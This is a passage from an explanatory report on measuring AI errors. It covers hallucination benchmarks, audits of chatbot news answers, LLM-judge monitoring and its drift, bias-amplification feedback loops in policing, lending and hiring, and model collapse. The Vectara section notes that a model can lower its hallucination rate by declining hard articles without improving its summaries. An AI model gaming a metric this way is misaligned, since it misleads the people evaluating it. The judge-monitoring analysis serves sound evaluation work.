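| Declined or partly right | 9 | 57 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 3% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 57% | 5% |

The cautious model looks far better on the last line, but it answers barely half as many questions correctly. Which model is preferable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that cannot hold much expert knowledge, has the third-lowest rate on the real benchmark. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered 8% wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 92%.

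Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, measures the other kind of error by having models summarise articles and counting the summaries that contain something the article does not support. After Vectara made the test harder in late 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10%, although the articles contained every fact they needed. The rate covers only the articles a model agrees to summarise, so a model can lower its rate by declining difficult ones. If a model made errors in 60 of 1,000 summaries, 40 of them on the 100 hardest articles, declining those 100 would lower its rate from 6% to 2.2% without improving its summaries.

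Neither benchmark measures how often a particular product makes things up. AA-Omniscience uses deliberately hard questions and tests what a model can recall, while many deployed assistants can search the web. Search helps, but the model may still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### Evidence from courts, newsrooms and research

The best-known examples of hallucination in use come from court cases. In May 2025 a special master in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief in a case against the insurer State Farm. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and it passed 500 entries in late 2025.

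A list of court cases involving false AI citations can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. It also leaves out false citations that nobody checked and those that a lawyer removed before filing. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while the share of them with false citations halved, the number of cases would still rise by 50%.

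A rate is easier to estimate for research papers because the total number of papers is known. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers (about 1%) accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. This figure does not show how often chatbots invent references, because nobody knows which authors used a chatbot or how many false references they caught.

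Audits avoid the problem by choosing the questions in advance and checking every answer. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries check about 3,000 answers from four assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Many of these problems were missing or misleading sources, and 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. These rates apply to the journalists' questions, which may be harder or easier than those ordinary users ask.

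The measured rate of false answers also depends on how often chatbots decline to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests ten chatbots on false claims in circulation. The share of replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while the share of questions that the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the share repeating the false claim rose from 26% to 35%. So about half of the 17-point rise came from chatbots answering questions that they used to decline.

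In healthcare, definitions of hallucination vary too much to give a single rate. A November 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, included 21 sources, only five of them empirical. It did not combine the results into one rate because the sources differed in design, setting and what they counted as a hallucination.

### Why the rate moves

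A new version of a model can answer more questions correctly and also guess more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22% to about 24% of all questions, which cancelled out the gain in correct answers in the net score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a similar pattern in Opus 5, which improved on Opus 4.8 overall but answered more often when uncertain. A provider can also change a hosted model without renaming it.

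Over the longer term, scores have still risen steeply. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Fable 5.2's score of 67 comes from version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version, so easier questions cannot explain the improvement.

Concept drift also makes a model worse even if nobody changes it. The model may still name a minister who has resigned or quote last year's tax threshold.

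The accuracy of an assistant that answers from a company's documents also depends on those documents. If somebody uploads a new refund policy and leaves the old one in place, the assistant may quote either. If somebody deletes a page, the assistant may guess at the missing information. A check that compares answers with the documents would catch the guess but pass a faithful quotation from the old policy.

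The error rate can also change when users ask different questions, even if the model and its documents stay the same. Suppose a benefits assistant is wrong on 2% of questions about common benefits and 20% of questions about rare ones. If rare benefits make up 10% of questions, the overall error rate is 3.8%. A news report that brings in more people with unusual cases could raise the share of questions about rare benefits to 30%, and the overall rate would rise to 7.4%.

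### Catching errors in live answers

The most direct check compares an answer with its sources. Software can split a reply into claims and search the documents for support for each one, or look up whether a cited court case exists. Looking up a case is easy and reliable, and it would have caught the invented cases in the State Farm brief. It would miss a real case cited for something the court never decided, so a reader or another model has to check for that.

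When there is no source to compare with, a team can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Two guesses spread evenly over *k* possible answers agree 1/*k* of the time, so the check works well for dates and names but poorly for yes-or-no questions, where two guesses agree half the time. It also fails when a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it. Asking twice and then having a model compare the answers takes three requests instead of one.

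Many teams therefore use a language model as a judge to check answers against the documents or its own knowledge. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* cites evidence that these judges favour longer answers and often pass fluent answers that contain subtle errors. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small models (at most 7 billion parameters) as judges of 49 answers on regulatory criteria such as data protection. They agreed with the reference annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Stronger judges would probably do better, but teams can easily test any judge for the order effect.

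*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) evaluates judges in more detail, reporting their AUC, their calibration, and the share of their mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. That share matters to a team that sends only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers, because the reviewers would never see the confident mistakes.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The share of answers a judge flags is not the share that are bad. Suppose a judge flags 6% of answers. Earlier tests against human reviewers showed that it catches 80% of bad answers and clears 97% of good ones, so it wrongly flags the other 3%. If π is the true share of bad answers, then

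0.06 = 0.80 × π + 0.03 × (1 − π)

which gives

π = (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 3.9%

Out of 10,000 answers, about 390 are bad. The judge flags 312 of them and misses 78. It also flags 288 of the 9,610 good answers, so 52% of its 600 flags are correct. A team that reported the 6% flag rate as the rate of bad answers would overstate the true rate of 3.9% by about half. If the team blocked every flagged answer, it would block almost as many good answers as bad ones.

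The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how well the team knows the judge's false-flag rate. If the judge clears 95% of good answers instead of 97%, the true rate is 1.3%, and if it clears 99%, the true rate is 6.3%. An error in the catch rate matters less, since a rate of 70% instead of 80% raises the estimate only from 3.9% to 4.5%. Measuring the 97% figure to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 good answers that people have checked.

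The catch rate is harder to measure because bad answers are rare. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains only about 39 bad ones, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 13 points around the 80%. A team can get more from the same effort by having experts check a random sample of the flagged answers and a separate random sample of the rest. If 52% of the flagged answers and 0.83% of the others turn out to be bad, the overall rate is

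0.06 × 52% + 0.94 × 0.83% ≈ 3.9%

This version needs no assumption about the judge's accuracy. Merad and colleagues also recommend splitting the sample by subject or type of user, since a judge may be reliable on arithmetic but poor on code.

### When the judge drifts

A judge is often a hosted model too, so its error rates can change without notice. Suppose an update makes the judge in the example stricter, so that it clears 95% of good answers instead of 97%. The share of answers it flags rises to 7.9%. If the team still applies the old correction, its estimated rate rises from 3.9% to 6.4%, and it looks for a fault in the assistant even though the assistant has not changed.

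The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a new version of the assistant makes errors that are more fluent. The true rate rises from 3.9% to 6%, but the judge now catches only half of the bad answers. It flags 5.8% of all answers, slightly fewer than before, and the old correction gives an estimate of 3.7%, which looks like an improvement.

Teams can guard against the judge becoming stricter by pinning its version and regularly rerunning it on a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. If its grades on that set change, the judge has changed. This check cannot detect the more fluent errors, because the fixed set contains only the old assistant's answers. To detect those, people have to keep grading a fresh random sample of live answers, which prediction-powered monitoring also requires.

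## How does a system's bias grow when its decisions shape its own data?

A system's overall error rate can stay the same while the system gets worse for one group. A speech recogniser that misunderstands 5% of requests overall might misunderstand 4% of requests from most users and 20% from the few with an uncommon accent.

Such gaps can arise when a system copies a pattern from its training data or strengthens it. If two thirds of the cooks in a photo collection are women, a model trained on that collection copies the pattern when it labels two thirds of the cooks in new photos as women. If it labels 84% of them as women, it has strengthened the pattern in a single training run. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, uses "bias amplification" only for this excess, so a model that reproduces a lopsided dataset has none. A gap can also grow over months of use if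 the system's decisions determine which data it gets next. Such a feedback loop can start from a copied bias, an amplified one or chance.

### Amplification in one training run

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a measure that later work builds on. For an activity *o* and a gender *g*, the bias score is

b(o, g) = photos of o that show g / photos of o that show a man or a woman

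In one of the two datasets, women appear in 66% of the training photos of people cooking, so the score is 0.66. The trained model labels the cook a woman in 84% of the cooking photos it finds in a new collection, which raises the score to 0.84, an amplification of 0.18. Zhao and colleagues averaged the change over all activities, using the score for the more common gender in each. The average was 0.050 for a model that recognised activities and 0.036 for one that recognised objects.

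Training for accuracy alone can produce this effect. Suppose half of the 100 photos don't show clearly whether the cook is a man or a woman. Since 66% of cooks are women, guessing "woman" for all the unclear photos gives the fewest mistakes. The model labels the 33 women and 17 men in the clear photos correctly and calls the other 50 cooks women, so it counts 83 women when there are only 66. A suitable training time or penalty on complexity may avoid amplification, according to a mathematical analysis of simplified models in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024).

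*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the original measure of bias amplification can get the sign wrong when a dataset contains more of one group. Suppose a dataset has 90 photos of men, 30 of whom are cooking, and 30 photos of women, 20 of whom are cooking. Men make up 60% of the cooks, so cooking counts as a male activity under this measure, even though only a third of the men cook and two thirds of the women do. A model that labels every woman as cooking and no man as cooking exaggerates the women's higher rate of cooking, but it scores −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

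For each group, their replacement compares how often the model predicts the activity with how often it occurs. *DPA* (2024), which proposes a further measure, gives the formula. In the example, the model predicts cooking for 100% of women instead of 67%, and for 0% of men instead of 33%. Both changes strengthen the existing pattern, so each counts as +0.33, and the average is also +0.33. The original measure counted only the group positively linked to an activity, so it would have ignored one of these changes.

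The new measure also separates two errors that need different repairs. In one dataset, men appeared in 70% of the keyboard photos, but in the model's predictions they appeared in 83%. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model labeled too many keyboard users as men, even though it detected too few keyboards in photos of men. The model also predicted "man" too often overall, in 75.6% of photos instead of 71.2%. When they adjusted the threshold for that label so that its predictions matched the true share, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

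Both measures use the training data as the standard, so a perfectly accurate model always scores zero. This is reasonable for labelling photos but less suitable for deciding who gets a loan or a visit from the police, because the records themselves may be biased.

### The policing loop

Predictive policing software estimates where crime will occur so that a police department can decide where to send patrols. The loop works like this:

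1. The department has more crime records from area A than from area B, perhaps only because officers used to patrol A more.
2. The software predicts more crime in A, and the department sends more officers there.
3. Those officers see and record offences in A. Nobody records similar offences in B.
4. The department refits the software on the new records, and it predicts even more crime in A.

According to *FairSense* (2025), a short-lived rise in crime or one inaccurate prediction may be enough to set this off.

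*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with an urn. Red balls represent recorded crimes in area A, and black balls represent recorded crimes in area B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends its only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

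With one ball of each colour at the start, A has a 50% chance of a visit. The officer goes to A and finds a crime, which adds a red ball. Two of the three balls are then red, and A's chance is 67%. After another crime in A, it is 75%. Then the officer happens to go to B and finds a crime there, and A's chance drops to 60%. Each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, so early luck has lasting effects.

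If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run split of patrols is random, and its distribution depends only on the urn's starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every split is equally likely. The researchers also used real records from the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379. If crime were equal in those areas, patrols would settle at about 62% to 38%, give or take 3 points. On average, the old disparity would stay the same, and the department would never discover that it was unjustified.

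Ensign and colleagues prove that if crime is even slightly more common in B than in A, B eventually gets all the patrols. In their example, an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The table shows how patrols shift on average in a simplified version, where a department divides 1,000 patrols each round based only on the previous round's records.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
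|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

A department that kept every record would shift its patrols far more slowly. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and we ignore luck, B gets 75% of the patrols only after more than two million recorded crimes. The proof is correct, but when crime rates are this similar and old records are kept, the result could take longer than any department will exist.

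Residents' crime reports also weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives B a final share of about 54%, while the correct share is 52%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports cannot remove the distortion entirely, but in this example they remove most of it. The calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally readily. If people in one area distrust the police and rarely call, the reports are biased too.

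### Correcting for where officers were

The proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes officers discover, with more discarded from the area that gets more patrols. Suppose crime is equally common in areas A and B, but A gets 900 patrols and B gets 100. If officers find crime on 10% of patrols, they record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department then keeps each record with a probability equal to the *other* area's share of patrols, so it keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, or nine from each on average. A department could instead keep all the records and divide each area's count by its share of patrols (90/0.9 and 10/0.1), which gives 100 for both.

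Ensign and colleagues proved that this makes the urn converge to the true ratio of crime rates. They then ran 300 one-year simulations of the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, on two areas of Oakland at a time. Without the correction, the predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle on the right ratio. The corrected predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio. To use the correction, a department must know how likely it was to send officers to each area. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search harder in one area, discarding records won't remove the resulting bias.

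### Has anyone seen the loop in a real city?

The best-known study of predictive policing, Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), is a simulation based on real records. Lum and Isaac used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived in Oakland and found them spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. They ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar.

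That result shows bias copied from data. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime in each targeted place, and added those crimes to the records. The algorithm's predictions for targeted places then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows only what would happen if patrols uncovered that much more crime.

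Critics pointed out that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the feedback result holds even if the map of drug users is wrong. That is true, but burglary victims usually call the police themselves, so the feedback loop should be weaker for burglary than for drug possession.

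The main field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses the results. Each day, officers were assigned at random to receive a map of 20 target areas from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's target areas as inside the analysts', but more crime occurred there, and arrests per crime were no higher.

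This is decent evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did, though The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders did the research. It is weak evidence about feedback, because the algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, which depend little on patrols, and the trial lasted only 167 to 239 days in each division. Equal results also would not show whether the analysts' maps were already biased.

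*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of PredPol's method using real crime records from Baltimore. It compared the method with hot-spot policing, an older practice that sends officers wherever past crimes cluster. PredPol's method was the most accurate in 87.5% of scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in 62.5%. But that gap widened over time in half of its scenarios, compared with a quarter for hot-spot policing. A city that replaced the software with hot-spot policing could therefore still have a feedback problem.

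### Applicants who never get the chance

A lender learns whether somebody repays only if it makes the loan. The American lender LendingClub rejected 337,277 of the 390,644 applications in the 2012 data, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026), so 86% have no repayment outcome. Researchers call this missing data the selective labels problem.

When a system's decisions determine what data it gets, some of its mistakes become permanent. Suppose a lender rejects any group whose observed default rate is higher than 10%. Two groups of borrowers both have a true rate of 8%, but the lender has made 5,000 loans to one and only 50 to the other. In the large group, the observed rate will almost certainly be close to 8%. In the small group, there is about a 21% chance that six or more of the 50 default, which gives a rate of at least 12%. If that happens, the lender stops lending to the group and gets no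 further data that could correct the estimate. If only one had defaulted, the lender would have made more loans and soon learned the true rate. The lender therefore corrects its underestimates of a group's risk but can keep its overestimates, which are more likely for small groups.

Lenders sometimes try to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. The default rate among all applicants would be 1.7% if every rejected applicant had repaid and 61% if none had. Any estimate in between relies on assumptions that the bank's data cannot confirm. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, which found that repeated retraining with such methods can raise accuracy while recall, the share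 of relevant cases that a model identifies, falls sharply.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines missing outcomes with the performative effects described earlier. The model first changes the applicants, and the lender then sees outcomes only for those it accepts. Refitting the model on accepted applicants alone would miss part of the change.

The direct remedy is to accept some people in order to learn about them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on applications to a large American company for jobs such as consulting and data science. They compared the company's recruiters with an ordinary model, which picks the applicants most likely to be hired, and an exploring model, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. Between two equally promising applicants, the exploring model picks the one whose prospects it can estimate less precisely.

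| Who selects for interview | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected who are hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Compared with the recruiters, the ordinary model halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, while the exploration model more than doubled it. A much larger share of the exploration model's selections were hired than of the recruiters', though its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. The applications were real, but the company did not use either model, so Li and colleagues used interviewed applicants with similar résumés to estimate outcomes for people whom recruiters never interviewed. Hiring also reflects the company's judgement, which may be biased.

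### Users who leave

Nobody has to reject people for them to disappear from the data. Someone whose accent a speech recogniser keeps misunderstanding may simply stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a group's size from one round to the next as

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

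Suppose the share of users who leave each round equals the error rate, and 1,000 new people from each group join every round. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, because 1,000 leave and 1,000 join. A group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000. At the next refit, the smaller group contributes only a third of the data. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it will raise the error for the small group to lower it slightly for the large group, and more of the small group will then leave.

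Bias can grow even when the two groups start out equal. In one simulation, both began with 1,000 users and similar, high accuracy. Random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, the refitted model favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost no users left.

Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, gives extra weight in training to the cases with the largest errors. This protects a badly served group even if nobody knows who belongs to it. They prove an upper limit on the worst-off group's error, provided the developer can say how small the smallest group might be. The method also improved minority users' satisfaction in an autocomplete experiment with paid online workers, but they did not test it on a deployed service.

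### When gaps stay constant or shrink

A gap grows when each round of decisions produces a larger gap in the next. If 10 extra points of patrols in one area lead to 12 extra points in the next round, the gap keeps growing. If they lead to six, it shrinks to 3.6 points in the round after that and soon almost vanishes, unless something else keeps renewing it. Using data that do not depend on the system's decisions, such as victims' reports, reduces how much of the gap carries over. So does correcting the data for patrols or sending some officers out at random.

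Hashimoto and colleagues derive a condition of this kind for departing users. For example, a service might have to give everyone the same number when half its users want −1 and half want +1. Zero treats both groups equally, but any move towards one group is a move away from the other. If users leave readily enough, a tiny imbalance grows until the service suits only one group. If a single model can serve both groups well, neither has to lose when the other gains, and a fair balance can last.

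A gap can also shrink for reasons unrelated to fairness. In the Baltimore simulations, the racial gap in patrols narrowed whenever patrols started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and then shifted towards the other's. PredPol's method shifted patrols towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used records of all crimes, and towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only records of aggravated assault. Semsar and colleagues expect such improvements to be temporary, because the gap can reach zero and then widen in the opposite direction.

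### Monitoring by group

A team can notice any of this only if it measures errors separately for each group. If a group makes up 5% of cases and its error rate triples from 5% to 15%, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point.

The check described earlier needs about 2,200 labelled cases per period to detect a rise from 5% to 7%. For a group that makes up 5% of cases, a random sample would need about 44,000 cases to include that many. If the team knows who belongs to the group, it can label 2,200 of the group's cases directly. This works for a busy chatbot, but a lender that makes 500 loans a month makes only 25 to the group, so it would need more than seven years to collect 2,200, even if it labelled every loan. The lender would also have data only on people it accepted, so it could not tell how many good borrowers it turned away. To measure that, it would have to approve a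 few randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise reject.

Auditors often have no record of who belongs to which group. American law bars lenders from collecting applicants' race or sex for most loans other than mortgages, and in Europe a company needs legal permission to process data on ethnicity, even for bias checks. Auditors therefore infer membership from names and addresses, which makes the comparison less accurate. Suppose the error rate is 10% in a group and 5% elsewhere, but only 70% of the people an auditor assigns to the group belong to it. The measured rate for the group is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 8.5%, so the gap appears to be at most 3.5 points instead of 5.

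Group checks can still find signs of bias in a working lender's decisions. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 loans that an American online platform made in 2019, with race and sex inferred from names. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn similar returns. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for other groups. The lender withheld its risk score, so the study rebuilt a model from the same inputs. This model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, which suggests that women paid too much for their loans and Black borrowers too little.

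The audit covers pricing at one lender in one year, so it cannot show whether the gaps were growing or whether the lender wrongly rejected people. Studies that follow a system for longer are rare. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for responsible AI, including monitors for demographic bias, and found that few had tested the tools in realistic or long-running use.

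Coots and colleagues also found that two ideas of fairness conflicted. In this case, a lender could not both ignore race and sex and charge equally risky people the same price. Adding race and sex to the model would make its risk estimates accurate for every group, but US law forbids this. It would also lower the approval rate for Black applicants by about three percentage points.

Such conflicts arise even with perfect predictions. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 60 of 100 in another. A perfect model would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. To approve 70% of each, the lender would have to reject ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would default. A monitor that compares approval rates would flag the perfect model. A monitor that compares the share of good borrowers rejected would flag the equalised version, which rejects ten of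 the 80 in the first group and none of the 60 in the second. The team therefore has to decide which gap matters before it sets an alarm level.

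## Do users and later models pick up a system's bias and magnify it?

A system can influence its future training data without making any decisions. A doctor who works with a slightly biased model for a year may start to judge scans the way the model does, and those judgements may become labels for the next model. A language model's text can end up on web pages that developers later collect as training data. Researchers have studied both feedback loops, mostly in the laboratory.

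### From people to a model and back

The best-known study of how bias feeds back between people and AI is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

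The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so unreliable that guessing the more common answer made its predictions more accurate, as with the unclear cooking photos. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on labels with the same bias but different amounts of noise.

| Labels used for training | Share correct | Excess of "more sad" in the labels | Excess in the network's answers |
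|---|---|---|---|
| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight bias | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

Next, 50 new people did the task alongside the network trained on people's answers. On each trial, they answered, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Glickman and Sharot tracked the first answers, so a rise in "more sad" answers would mean that people had learned the bias and were not simply copying the network. People answered "more sad" 50% of the time before working with the network, 51% in the first block of trials with it and 61% in the sixth and last block.

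The bias did not rise in this way when people replaced the network. A second group studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's 53%. People who were shown the second group's answers while judging faces stayed at about 51%.

Both the network's stronger bias and its reputation contributed. Users who were told that the network was another participant reached only 55% in the last block. People who saw human answers labelled as an AI's also reached 55%. The label had a larger effect on how often people changed their answer after a disagreement. They did so about 32% of the time if they believed they were disagreeing with an AI, whether or not they were, compared with 11% to 17% if they believed it was a person.

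Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on its users' answers, so the experiment covers only one pass through the feedback loop. The users also ended up a little less biased than the network. No independent team appears to have repeated the whole experiment, but several have tested whether bias passes from system to user.

### Accurate systems improve judgement

An accurate system can also improve people's judgment. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up where people saw only the biased algorithm, they overestimated by 5 points, a fifth of its bias. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced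 them more, although the measured influence of the two was equal.

The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of its images showed White men. Participants picked the most likely financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They picked the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly.

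### After the AI is switched off

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long a learned bias lasts, but Vicente and Matute (2026) did so over a few minutes in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture. An AI advised them on 60 pictures. Its advice was always wrong when 60% of the cells were dark and always right otherwise. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. The table shows errors on the 60%-dark pictures in the third experiment, which had 243 participants.

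| Group | Errors in the first 60 pictures | Errors in the last 25, with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |
| Had advice and a warning that AI can be wrong or biased | 32% | 15% |
| Had advice and no warning | 35% | 24% |

The task was easy, as the first row shows, yet people followed advice they could see was wrong and kept making some of the same mistakes after the AI was turned off. It is less certain that the warning helped. Once the advice stopped, only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had advice, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. An earlier experiment with 198 participants found a clearer benefit from the warning.

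There is little evidence about longer periods. Vicente and Matute cite a case study in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, but a case study can't rule out other causes as well as an experiment can.

People seem to need to find out when a system was wrong before they trust it less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted how much they relied on an assistant when they got feedback after each conversation. Among 128 students who got no feedback, reliance did not change over time, whether the assistant's record was good or bad. Lenders and many doctors also work without quick feedback.

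### Language models as advisers

Language models can pass on social biases too. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, had 782 people choose character traits for strangers from photos of their faces, first alone and then with advice. Advice that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias. In one experiment with unexplained recommendations, people took on 46% of the bias in the stereotyped advice but only 29% of the bias in the contradicting advice. When GPT-3.5 wrote the advice as short character descriptions, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

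The researchers told GPT-3.5 which traits to describe, so the results do not measure its own bias. The advice also stayed on the screen while people chose, so the experiments show that people follow biased advice but not that they learn from it.

In a simulated hiring study, people closely followed a biased system's recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people simulated AI recommendations on job applicants. According to University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the applicants were equally qualified men, and participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was severely biased, they picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time, as HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports. Reviewers might resist more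 if following the AI meant choosing a weaker applicant, which it never did here. Even so, the result casts doubt on human review as a safeguard against biased tools. HCAMag cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review.

Biased suggestions can also shift people's opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. The assistant's users reported attitudes that had moved towards that side, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warnings did not prevent this,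 whether people read them before or after writing. Perhaps warnings help mainly when people can check the answer themselves, for example by looking at the cells again.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that people's biased decisions then enter the data for the next model, completing a feedback loop. Experiments support each step, but none of them followed a bias through the whole loop.

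### How repeated training loses rare cases

The second loop arises when a model learns from text an earlier model wrote, even if nobody's judgement changes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 texts, one of which mentions a certain rare disease. A model learns all the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, neither the next model nor any later one trained this way will write about the disease.

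Common topics are much less likely to disappear than rare ones. The table gives the approximate chance that a topic has disappeared if each model trains only on 1,000 texts generated by the previous model.

| Share of the original texts | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 5 rounds | Gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1% | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 10% | almost never | almost never | almost never |

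These losses come from chance alone, since the model in the example makes no errors. Real models also make errors, which later models learn.

Shumailov and colleagues described this decline in 2023 and called it model collapse. Their work, which appeared in *Nature* in 2024, led to widespread concern that AI-written web pages would spoil the training data of future models.

### Keeping the real data

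In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the danger comes from throwing the real data away. When they kept the real data and added generated data to it, collapse no longer occurred.

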